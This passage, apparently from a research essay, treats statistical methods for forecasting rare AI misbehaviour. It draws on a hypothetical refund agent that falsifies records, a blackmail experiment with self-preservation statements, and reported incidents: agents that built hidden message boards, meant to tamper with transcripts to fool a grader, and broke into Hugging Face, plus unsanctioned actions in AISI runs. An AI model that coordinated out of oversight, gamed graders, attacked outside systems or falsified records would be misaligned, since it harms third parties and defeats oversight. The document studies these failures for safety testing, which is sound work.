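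Eshra and colleagues used random strings of tokens as prompts, so they warn against reading their results as rates in deployment. Their method also needs a severity score that rises gradually. Response length is such a score, but an order record is either false or not, so the tester would need some measure of how close the agent came to falsifying it.

### Many prompts once, or a few prompts many times

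Suppose the tester can do 3,000 runs and the agent falsifies one record in 1,000 on average. The agent might have the same small chance of falsifying the record in every dispute, or one dispute in 1,000 might make it falsify the record every time.

| Design | Chance of a clean sample if harm is spread evenly | Chance of a clean sample if harm is concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 disputes, one run each | 5% | 5% |
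| 30 disputes, 100 runs each | 5% | 97% |

With one run per dispute, the zero-failure bound applies to the average customer in both cases, but with 100 runs per dispute it applies only if harm is spread evenly. A sample without failures can't show whether it is. Running each of many prompts once is the better way to get an upper limit on the overall rate.

One run can't show how dangerous a prompt is. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, first taking one response per request, with the model always choosing its most likely next token. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 sampled responses per request, Llama had given at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. Almost all the requests that looked safe for Llama on a single try therefore had either a small chance of producing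 a harmful response or a chance too small to detect.

Repeated runs matter most when an attacker can try the same request many times or share it with others. Jones and colleagues also need repeated runs, or probabilities read directly from the model, to make their forecasts, because a single run of a query gives a score of 0 or 1.

Running one prompt many times may still reveal little about how a model responds to very similar prompts. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, another small model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question on how to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the chance was 19%. A practical compromise would be to run each prompt in a large random sample once, then use repeated runs or importance sampling on the prompts that seem most dangerous and on rewordings of them. The first stage would give the overall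 limit, and the second would look for prompts where risk is concentrated.

### Checking forecasts against deployment

Most of these studies simulate deployment with another set of test prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts with rates of misbehaviour after real releases. The OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had a new model write one. They measured how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then applied the same graders to real conversations after the new model's release. For GPT-5.4, they finalised the forecasts before looking at the real rates.

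Over three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a simple forecast would achieve some of that correlation, because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common and rare ones rare. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, although they did better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real software.

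This is good evidence about misbehaviour common enough to count, but it doesn't test whether the results extrapolate to rarer events. Williams and colleagues note that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing at least one would be about 10%.

The same procedure could test tail forecasts. Before releasing a model, a developer would publish the expected number of cases of each of several rare behaviours in, say, the first billion conversations, with a range. A behaviour with a true rate of one in 10 million should occur about 100 times, give or take 20, so the developer could detect a forecast that was wrong by a factor of two. The developer would have to do this for several models and count low forecasts separately from high ones, because forecasts that were repeatedly too low, as they were for toxic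 prompts, would be unsafe to rely on even if the average error were small.

Finding those 100 cases would be difficult. An automatic monitor that wrongly flagged one conversation in 100,000 would produce 10,000 false alarms, which people or a more accurate system would have to review. The reviewers would also need to check a sample of unflagged conversations, preferably ones the monitor rated as borderline, because a monitor that missed most cases would make a low forecast look accurate. If the developer corrected the model after the first few failures, later conversations would no longer test the original forecast. The developer could avoid this by rerunning saved conversations with the original weights in a closed environment, where a false record couldn't affect a customer.

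## What a measured rate says about one deployed instance

A developer who correctly forecasts 100 harmful conversations in a billion still doesn't know which ones will be harmful. Suppose long testing has shown that the refund agent falsifies the record in 1% of runs with the company's own prompt and tools. When a customer opens a dispute, 1% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that this particular instance will falsify the record, if the company knows nothing special about the dispute and the instance hasn't written anything yet. Once the instance has started writing, that estimate could be far too high or far too low.

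### The reference class problem

The 1% is a frequency in a group of runs, and every instance belongs to many such groups. The new instance is handling a refund dispute over more than $500 with a customer who has threatened to sue, and each of those details puts it in a different group. If the agent falsifies 1% of all records but 8% of those in disputes with a legal threat, both figures are true, and it isn't obvious which one gives the chance that this instance will falsify its record. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, where the reference class is the group whose frequency supplies the probability for a single case.

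Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who identified probabilities with frequencies, recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But narrower classes have fewer members, and if the company keeps adding details, the class will eventually contain only this dispute. The frequency of false records in that class will be either 0% or 100%, and nobody will know which until the dispute is over. Narrow classes can also have different rates. The agent might falsify 8% of records when there is a legal threat and 0.2% when the customer has been with the company for ten years. If the company has no data on ten-year customers who threaten to sue, it has no better reason to use one figure than the other.

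In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that every informative theory of probability has some version of this problem, including theories that have nothing to do with frequencies. He proposes treating all probabilities as relative to a condition. "The chance of a false record is 1%" is then incomplete, just as "Lyon is 400 km away" is incomplete without a starting point. The 1% and the 8% no longer conflict, because they have different conditions. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which condition we should use when we have to act.

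Calling the probability only a degree of belief doesn't help much. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) replies to a similar proposal about medicine, arguing that a doctor who treats a probability as a belief about one patient still has to decide which objective facts about the patient should affect it.

Some groups are so uniform that the problem hardly arises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a radium atom, which has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying in a year. Nothing we could learn about one radium atom would make it more or less likely to decay than another. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wanted all reference classes to be like this, so that dividing them further would never change the probability.

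Like atoms, instances that start from the same weights, setup and input meet Salmon's standard before they produce any text, if we ignore the random numbers they are about to use. Once they start writing, they differ, as patients do, in ways that affect what they do next.

### Long-run and single-case propensities

Karl Popper introduced the propensity theory of probability in 1957. On this theory, a probability is a tendency of an experimental arrangement, such as a coin and the way someone tosses it. *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* finds two accounts in his early papers of what this tendency produces, either a certain frequency of heads over many tosses or the result of each single toss.

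Gillies (2000), in *Varieties of propensity*, divides later theories into long-run and single-case theories and defends a long-run version. On his view, a probability belongs to a set of repeatable conditions. The 1% would belong to the refund agent's setup, and it could sensibly guide bets on the next instance without stating a further fact about that instance. On single-case theories, each instance has its own chance. David Miller and the later Popper held that this chance depends on the complete state of the world at the time, while James Fetzer held that it depends on all the causally relevant conditions.

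Long-run and single-case theories of probability can disagree widely about coins and patients, because nobody can repeat the complete circumstances of one toss or one illness. They disagree much less about a language model, because a tester can take everything an instance has written so far and sample 1,000 continuations with the same weights and settings. Continuing from exactly that text is a repeatable condition, so someone with Gillies's view can assign a long-run probability to an outcome under it. Someone who prefers single-case chances will usually use the same number.

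They would still disagree about the random numbers. Most services use a pseudo-random generator, whose internal state fixes all the numbers it will produce. If the complete state of the world includes the generator's state, then the instance's chance of choosing a particular next token is either 0 or 1, and the softmax probabilities describe only our ignorance. On the long-run theory, the tester can leave the generator's state out of the repeatable conditions and keep the 1%. This seems better for safety testing, since nobody can predict a run from the generator's state without carrying out the run.

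Suárez (2014), in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, criticises another part of Gillies's theory, its claim that propensities are probabilities. The two are easy to distinguish in a language model. The weights give the model its tendencies and stay the same, while the probability of a false record changes with every text token.

### How branching changes an instance's risk

Suppose that in 2% of runs the refund agent writes, early in its reasoning, that the customer is probably lying. Half of those runs end in a false record, and no other run does. The overall rate is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. After that point in the reasoning, an instance's chance of falsifying the record is 50% if it wrote that the customer is probably lying and zero if it didn't, so a company that had read the reasoning would be wrong to quote 1% for any of its instances.

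The testers measured correctly, since 1% is the average of 50% and zero, weighted by how many runs are on each branch. The same holds at any later point in the run. If we took every prefix of 200 text tokens, calculated the chance of harm from each, and averaged the results by how often each prefix occurs, we would get 1% again. As runs continue, the individual chances move towards 0 or 100%, but their average stays at 1%.

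This gives a useful limit. Let p be the overall rate, and let s be the share of runs that at some point reach a prefix from which the chance of harm is at least c. At least s × c of all runs must then end in harm, so

s ≤ p ÷ c

If the rate is 1%, at most 2% of instances can ever reach a 50% chance of falsifying the record, and at most 10% can ever reach a 10% chance. The example above is the worst case that this limit allows. If deployment resembles the test, a low rate therefore guarantees that few instances will ever have a substantial chance of doing harm, but it doesn't identify which ones.

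The example also illustrates Humphreys' paradox, a difficulty for the propensity theory. Every run that ends in a false record contains the remark about lying, so the probability of the remark given a false record is 100%. But the false record came later, so it can't have had any tendency to produce the remark. If all probabilities are causal tendencies, it is hard to see what this 100% could be. On a long-run theory, it could be the frequency of the remark among runs with false records. Gillies uses the paradox to compare the long-run and single-case theories. It also matters to anyone monitoring an agent, because they have to reason backwards from what an instance wrote to the branch it is probably on.

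### Finding the forks

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) studied how abruptly chances change in real runs of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time. After the model answered a question, the researchers went back to each token in the answer, took every alternative with at least a 5% probability, up to ten per position, and sampled 30 continuations from each alternative. Another model extracted the final answers. This took about a million tokens per question, so the researchers used only around 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

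They then used a statistical model to look for points where the mix of final answers changed suddenly.

| Task | Answers with at least one sudden change |
|---|---|
| Following a coin through several flips | 0% |
| Ending a short story | 7% |
| Maths word problems, open answer | 27% |
| Maths word problems, multiple choice | 30% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Exam questions from many subjects | 43% |
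| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |

One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Up to the 34th text token, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The model then wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin", and almost every continuation from there ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. This fork is easy to explain, since the model had just named the wrong person. A fork in a maths problem was much harder to anticipate, because a person reading the transcript would have had no reason to stop at that point. The most common final answer was $3,528 if the next text token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was "by".

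Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the probability that an answer would get from start to finish without meeting a token that would have greatly changed the outcome. This probability averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. They counted a change as great if, on a question with two possible answers, it would have moved about 42% of the probability from one to the other. They suggest that fixed safety tests may therefore be brittle, because real users could lead a model down a path that the test never reached.

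Estimates from 20 or 30 continuations are rather noisy, however. If half of all continuations from two neighbouring positions end in harm, and a tester samples 20 from each, the counts of harmful continuations will differ by four or more over a quarter of the time. A tester who saw 8 at one position and 12 at the next might think the token in between had changed the probability of harm when it had not.

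Two years later, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), a partly overlapping team, checked in *Forking Fast* how much of the variation was noise of this kind. They ran two small open models on 100 exam questions and sampled 200 continuations for every likely next step, at each token for one model and at each sentence for the other. This took 1.77 billion tokens. With this many samples, the curves became smooth almost everywhere, and most of the apparent jumps disappeared. The differences between repeated estimates shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as expected from chance alone. But some sharp changes remained. In one analysis, at least a fifth of the probability moved to other answers between neighbouring positions on 21 questions.

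So only a few text tokens matter much. The toy case exaggerates this real pattern by making nearly all the risk depend on one remark.

Finding forks this way takes a lot of computation, and shortcuts tend to fail near forks, where accuracy matters most. Bigelow and colleagues wrote a program that averages neighbouring positions between forks. With five continuations per position, it was about as accurate as 25 without averaging, but at the largest forks it was slightly worse than the raw data. They also tried sampling at fewer positions. Near forks, estimates from every fourth text token put about 7% of the probability on the wrong answers, and estimates from every sixteenth put 16% there because they had effectively missed the fork. These results are all from multiple-choice questions with fairly short answers, so they don't show how often a fork separates a harmless action from a harmful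 one.

### Causes and warning signs

Macar and colleagues did use resampling on harmful behaviour, in the blackmail experiment described earlier. They used 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models. A model would often drop a sentence and then make the same point a few lines later, so they kept resampling until the point no longer reappeared in the transcript. They then compared the outcomes with and without it.

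Declarations of self-preservation were the easiest sentences to remove, usually taking one to four attempts. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points if there were two equally likely outcomes. Sentences that planned the threatening email had a larger effect.

They describe this as a null finding, not as proof that self-preservation plays no part, since a model's internal states may not match what it writes. The choice of transcripts also limits the result. All of them ended in blackmail, so the run may already have been heading toward blackmail by the time a declaration appeared. The same declaration might have more effect in a run that could still end differently.

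A sentence can predict an outcome well without affecting it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job applicants. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time, but it caused almost none of the rejections, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. The runs that contain such a sentence are still a good reference class for estimating an instance's risk. Preventing the harm, however, requires finding its cause, because deleting the sentence would not help.

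Risk can also build up without a fork. Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and picked 40 pieces of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. In most cases the rate rose gradually, and no single sentence was responsible. An instance of the refund agent could drift towards falsifying a record in the same way, and a reviewer looking for one alarming remark would not find any.

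### How much runs with a shared prefix are worth

If instances settle into different branches, a tester has to be careful when counting the separate observations in a set of runs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how alike runs are when they share a prefix. They asked two open models whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

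For each of 30 cases of each kind, they had the model reason about the question five times without committing itself to a number. From each of the five pieces of reasoning, they then asked five separate times for a probability. That made 750 answers per model for each kind of question. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. (This is the intraclass correlation again, with prefixes in place of questions.)

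In a further experiment, they used an instance's stated probabilities to predict its decisions, such as whether to vote against the player, and vice versa. Predictions were better, sometimes much better, when both came from the same piece of reasoning, but they still beat guessing when the two came from different pieces. Instances of one model evidently have a lot in common, as we would expect from their shared weights, but each also differs in ways that can't be learned from the others.

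The correction that Kaur used for groups of related prompts also applies to runs that share a prefix, and it is easy to derive. Suppose a tester takes k prefixes and samples m continuations from each, for a total of n = km runs. Let σ² be the variance of a single run's score. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs with the same prefix, and assume that runs with different prefixes are independent. The total score of the m runs from one prefix has variance

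mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first term comes from the m runs themselves, and the second from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of them, each with covariance ρσ². Adding up the k prefixes multiplies this by k. To get the variance of the mean score, we divide by n², which leaves

Var(mean score) = σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ n

Independent runs would give σ² divided by their number. The n runs are therefore worth

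n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones, which statisticians call the effective sample size. With 20 prefixes, 5 continuations from each, and ρ = 0.5, the 100 runs are worth 100 ÷ 3, or about 33.

| Continuations from each of 20 prefixes | Total runs | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 36 | 27 |
| 5 | 100 | 71 | 33 |
| 10 | 200 | 105 | 36 |
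| 50 | 1,000 | 169 | 39 |
| Unlimited | – | 200 | 40 |

At ρ = 0.5, no number of continuations can make 20 prefixes worth more than 40 independent runs.

Smolin and Wilder measured stated probabilities, not harmful acts, so their figure of one half may not hold for false records. The figure also depends on the length of the shared prefix. Two runs that share only their first word are nearly independent, while two that share everything up to the last sentence will nearly always end the same way. In the toy case, though, ρ is also close to one half for prefixes that extend just past the remark about lying. The variance between branches is 0.02 × 0.5² − 0.01², or 0.0049, and the total variance is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099, so ρ is 0.495. With 20 such prefixes and 5 continuations from each, the tester has a 68% chance of seeing no false record, compared with 37% for 100 independent runs.

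All this applies to estimates of the overall rate. If the company is worried about one instance that has already called its customer a liar, it needs continuations from that instance's own prefix. A hundred of them would estimate the instance's chance of falsifying the record to within about 10 percentage points either way, and the other 19 prefixes would add very little.

### From groups to individuals

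Psychologists have argued for decades over a similar inference from groups to individuals. Most studies in psychology measure many people once or a few times, and readers then apply the results to one person over time. This can lead to serious errors. For example, people who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they have had more practice. But a typist who speeds up will probably make more.

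Peter Molenaar (2004), in *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science*, used a mathematical result to identify when findings about a group can be applied to an individual. Variation between people matches variation within a person over time only if the process is ergodic, which requires that every person follow the same statistical pattern and that the pattern stay the same over time. Molenaar thought that hardly any psychological process meets both conditions.

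*Lack of Group-to-Individual Generalizability Is a Threat to Human Subjects Research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) compared variation within groups with variation within individuals, using data from six studies that had measured the same people many times. Group and individual averages agreed to some extent, but the variance was two to four times as large within individuals. Anyone who relied on the group data would therefore have been too confident about individuals.

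The refund agent meets both of Molenaar's conditions much more easily than people do, as long as it starts afresh with every dispute. All its instances have the same weights and settings, and nothing carries over from one dispute to the next, so its behaviour can't change with experience. The company built the system this way, so nobody has to assume that the conditions hold. If disputes keep arriving in the same mixture, the rate over a year of service will match the rate among 1,000 test runs on disputes from that mixture.

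They can both fail if the company gives the agent a memory. Suppose each instance now works for months and keeps notes for later disputes. In every dispute, it has a one-in-1,000 chance of saving a note advising it to "correct" records that favour the customer. It never falsifies records before it has such a note, and it falsifies half of them afterwards. A tester who gives fresh instances one dispute each will never see a false record, even in a million runs. After 693 disputes, half of the deployed instances will have the note, and the average rate of false records will be 25%. No instance has that rate, since half are at zero and half are at 50%.

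The parallel with psychology is close here, and the remedy is much the same: following individuals over time. The tester needs some instances that work through hundreds of disputes in a row. These long runs are an inefficient way to measure how a fresh instance behaves, but short runs can't detect the problem, however many there are. After release, the company could keep a log for each instance. If one had handled 300 disputes without a false record, the rule of three would put its rate below 1%, but only if its rate had stayed the same throughout. A note the instance saved yesterday could have changed that rate, which would make the whole log irrelevant.

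Unlike a psychologist studying a person, the company can also read the instance's notes, test a copy of the instance with the same notes on 100 old disputes, or delete the notes. If it clears every instance's memory after 50 disputes, fewer than 5% of instances will ever have the harmful note. The instances would also lose anything useful they had learned, and for some jobs that loss would be too great.

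### What monitoring adds

Before release, the company can know only the rate for a class of instances. Once an instance is running, the company can read what the instance has written so far and place it in a narrower class. Suppose an automatic monitor checks the refund agent's reasoning in the toy case. It flags 90% of instances on the dangerous branch and misses the other 10% because their wording is unusual. It also wrongly flags 1% of instances not on that branch.

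| What the company knows | Share of instances | Chance of a false record |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pre-release rate | 100% | 1% |
| The monitor flagged the instance | 2.8% | 32% |
| The monitor did not flag it | 97.2% | 0.1% |

The flagged instances make up 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01, or 2.8%, of the total. About 65% of them are on the dangerous branch, and half of those will falsify the record, so about 32% of flagged instances will falsify it. If the company stops every flagged instance, the rate among customers falls from 1% to 0.1%.

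The earlier tests are still useful alongside monitoring, because the 32% depends on how common the dangerous branch is. If only one run in 5,000 took that branch and the monitor worked just as well, a flagged instance would have about a 0.9% chance of falsifying the record. The company can't tell from one flag how common the branch is, so it needs the pre-release rate, or a large number of reviewed flags, to estimate how likely a flag is to be correct.

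The company could learn more about a flagged instance by pausing it and running copies from the same prefix, with a simulated customer and a copy of the database. After 20 continuations, an instance on the dangerous branch would almost certainly have produced several false records, and a wrongly flagged one would have produced none. Macar and colleagues think resampling currently takes too much compute for live monitoring and is better suited to studying transcripts afterwards. That is true of resampling every sentence of every conversation, but running 20 continuations once for each flagged instance would add only about 0.56 runs per dispute on average.

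The copies have an advantage over ordinary tests because they begin with a real customer's messages, which contain no signs of a test. They might lose this advantage if the simulated customer replies in a way that no real one would, since the copies might then behave differently from the original.

A more serious limit is that monitoring helps only if there is some delay between the fork and the harm. If the agent's reasoning looks ordinary until it writes the command that changes the record, nothing earlier in the transcript will put the instance in a high-risk class. The company would have to check the command before its software carries it out. It would not need a probability at that stage, because it could compare the proposed change with the facts of the dispute and block the change if they conflict.

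In the many cases where the company needs a probability, it can check its estimates. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the reference class problem for forecasts about many individuals at once, although they can't solve it for a single forecast about one individual. The company could collect all the instances that it gave a 30% chance of falsifying the record, let copies of them continue in a closed environment, and see whether about 30% of the copies falsify it. It could repeat the check for disputes with legal threats, for large refunds, and for instances with long memories. If the estimates were accurate in each group, the company would have good grounds for using them to decide which instances to stop, even though it could never show that 30% was the right figure for any one instance.

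## When many instances run together

Even if the company correctly estimates each instance's chance of failing, it doesn't know how many will fail on the same day. Suppose 1,000 instances of the refund agent each handle one dispute a day, and each has a 1% chance of falsifying the record. If they fail independently, the company should expect 10 false records a day, and on nearly 98% of days it will get between 4 and 17. Now suppose that false records come only from what engineers call a common-cause failure, in this case a corrupted policy file that every instance reads. The file is corrupted on 1% of days, and on those days all 1,000 instances falsify their records. Each instance still has a 1% chance of failing, and the average is still 10 false records a day, but the company will see none on 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 on the other.

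Testers can't tell these cases apart by testing single runs. A tester who spreads the runs over many days will find a rate of about 1% in both. But if a tester does 1,000 runs on one day, there is a 99% chance that the file is fine that day and every run is clean. The zero-failure bound would then put the rate below 0.3%, which is wrong because the runs weren't independent.

Most real cases presumably lie somewhere in between. If p is the failure rate and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two instances, the number of failures among n instances has variance

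np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This is the formula for runs with a shared prefix, rewritten for a count. With 1,000 instances and a 1% rate, the average is 10 in every row below.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that an instance fails, given that another has | Standard deviation of the number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 31.6 |
| 1 | 100% | 99.5 |

A correlation of 0.01 between instances would be very hard to notice in a test of a few instances, but it more than triples the spread of the total across 1,000.

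### What makes instances fail together

Instances with the same weights and setup draw separate random numbers, so a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely. It is still evidence about the others, because the company doesn't know the true failure rate. The greater danger is that anything else the instances share, such as a badly worded instruction, will affect them all in much the same way. A thousand human clerks would misread that instruction in different ways, and some would ask what it meant.

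If the company adds a sentence to the shared prompt and it happens to encourage false records, the rate changes for every instance at once. A change to shared information, such as the policy file, has the same effect, but it can happen while the instances are working and without anyone editing the setup.

Communication between instances lets a chance event in one run affect the others, and it can change the average outcome as well as the spread. Suppose an attack requires two discoveries, and each instance has a one-in-1,000 chance of making each one. If 1,000 instances work in isolation, there is only about a 0.1% chance that any of them makes both. If they share what they find, each discovery has a 63% chance of turning up somewhere in the group, so the group will have both about 40% of the time.

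### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Their joint report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, based partly on the joint investigation, so the two reports aren't fully independent evidence.

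OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require a working attack on a piece of software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in software they all used, and they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack, according to an AI classifier whose work Wijk and colleagues could check only partly by hand.

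The share of agents that joined depends heavily on which agents we count.

| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | Tens of thousands | 3.5%, if there were 20,000 |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

None of these figures is the model's rate of attacking outside companies. The first includes agents that never found the board, and the second includes some that had stopped before the attack began. The figures also combine two models, with about 95% of the attackers running on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol accounted for about 10% of the agents on the board, so a Sol agent there was perhaps half as likely to join the attack as one running on the research model, although the two models may have had different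 tasks and budgets.

All the sources of dependence seem to have contributed. The agents had a problem in common, because many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

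After reading the research paper on ExploitGym, the agents also wrongly concluded that a grader would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, apparently to fool the grader they expected. Hundreds of agents made the same mistake, and counting it as hundreds of separate mistakes would be misleading.

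One detail of the incident helps separate the effects of shared weights from those of communication. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Later, a third agent looked at a mailbox and copied it. The first two agents, which had similar training, probably reached the same solution separately, whereas the third learned it from the board.

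Communication mattered most for the attack itself. On 11 July, after one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the classifier labelled 97 as wanting information about the grader and only 25 as mentioning an assignment or a division of labour. These labels are unchecked, but they suggest that most agents weren't simply following orders, and that their motive came from their tasks and the means from the board. One agent recognised that what it was doing was out of scope, but gave both reasons for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

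### One observation or 1,200

The incident provides many observations of some things and only one of others. It includes about 1,200 cases of an agent reacting to messages it found from other agents. These cases aren't independent, since an agent that arrived on 8 July found requests for help and one that arrived on 11 July found a busy attack in progress. But they are still far more informative than a single case.

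The 700 agents that joined are only one case for judging whether a group of such agents will attack an outside company, because they were responding to the same discovery and a few coordinators directed much of the group's work. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received assignments that traced back to one agent. If that agent had stopped on its first day, the group might have developed quite differently.

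One case is very weak evidence of how often groups do this. A single trial could produce an attack even if only 5% of such groups attacked anyone. This group also wasn't chosen at random, because people investigated it after it had attacked someone.

There is better evidence that message boards form repeatedly. Agents had built one during training in May, and agents taking ExploitGym used another in late June. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software these agents were using, which erased their messages. After the test restarted, new agents were communicating again within about a day, so they evidently didn't need the old messages. But the research model had trained while the earlier boards existed, so even these groups weren't independent of one another.

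Some of what the agents did could not happen in a test of one agent. Several ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances of passing, because the results would help others on the board. An agent tested alone has no other agents to help, so no number of isolated runs could measure how often this happens.

### The agents that didn't join

Fewer than 10% of the 533 agents, or at most 53, stayed out of the attack. Wijk and colleagues describe one that decided the activity was malicious and that it should keep away. Another went on with the attack but avoided actions that might have shut down Hugging Face's servers. So the model and the message board alone didn't determine how each agent behaved, and a tester who had watched only the agent that kept away could have formed a very favourable impression of the model. But the report doesn't count the agents that refused on principle, and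 some of those that stayed out may just have been busy with something else.

The tens of thousands of agents that never found the board show even less about willingness to attack. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to reach the board, so many of the others may have finished before finding it.

One instance's refusal protects nobody if another instance does what the first refused to do. If each of 1,000 independent agents has a 99% chance of refusing to start an attack, at least one will almost certainly start one. If the agents communicate, the others may then follow.

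Extra instances are a poor safeguard when they all have the same blind spot. None of the 1,200 agents raised the alarm. If each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that none would is about 1 in 170,000. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that even considered telling a human. Some of them saw no obvious way to do it, and others thought it wasn't their task.

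Communication did sometimes make agents more restrained. One agent asked on the board whether it could email a researcher for access to some data. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea, even though the objector had probably joined the attack.

The investigation had a similar dependence problem. Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, and found that it often uncritically favored the agent whose transcript it was reading. Ten more Sol reviewers would probably have had the same bias.

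### The 122 runs at AISI

The AISI tests discussed earlier, in which 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, look much more like separate observations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, the July runs covered two simulated networks and seven models.

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. There were 19 such actions in total, an average of 0.156 per run. This doesn't mean that 15.6% of runs had one, because 19 actions in a single run would give the same average. If the 19 actions had been spread across runs at random, they would have affected about 18 runs, so they were clearly clustered.

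The rates also differ by model. Sol's two actions came from one run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

If the runs were independent and Mythos 5 and Sol had the same true rate, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten runs only about 2% of the time.

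The runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. AISI writes that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and traces most of them to one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. The intervals in the table are therefore too narrow, and the nine Mythos 5 runs may count as far fewer than nine independent observations.

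AISI could find out how much this matters by sorting the runs by start time. Runs that began before the first agent left any material behind can't have been influenced by it, so they would give a better estimate of what Mythos 5 does by itself. If unsanctioned actions were much more common among later runs that found the material, communication would be the likely cause. AISI could also compare runs with and without the faulty prompt. But with only 43 Mythos 5 runs, these groups might be too small to support firm conclusions.

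### Sampling whole groups

Someone who holds the probability view can reasonably reply that a group is just a larger setup, which includes the number of instances, their tasks and any channels between them. One run of the whole group then counts as one observation. The group has a definite probability of causing harm, and a tester can estimate it by running the whole group many times, starting from scratch each time.

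Testing whole groups is right in principle, but it is expensive. Showing with 95% confidence that the attack rate is below 5% takes 59 groups without an attack, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of computing credit just to analyse one group.

Smaller groups would be cheaper to test but might not behave like large ones. Suppose each agent that joins an attack persuades one in 1,000 of the agents that can read its messages to join too. In a group of 500, each attacker recruits half an agent on average, so an attack dies out after about two agents. In a group of 2,000, each attacker recruits two, and the attack can spread through most of the group. Tests on only the smaller groups would give little warning of this spread.

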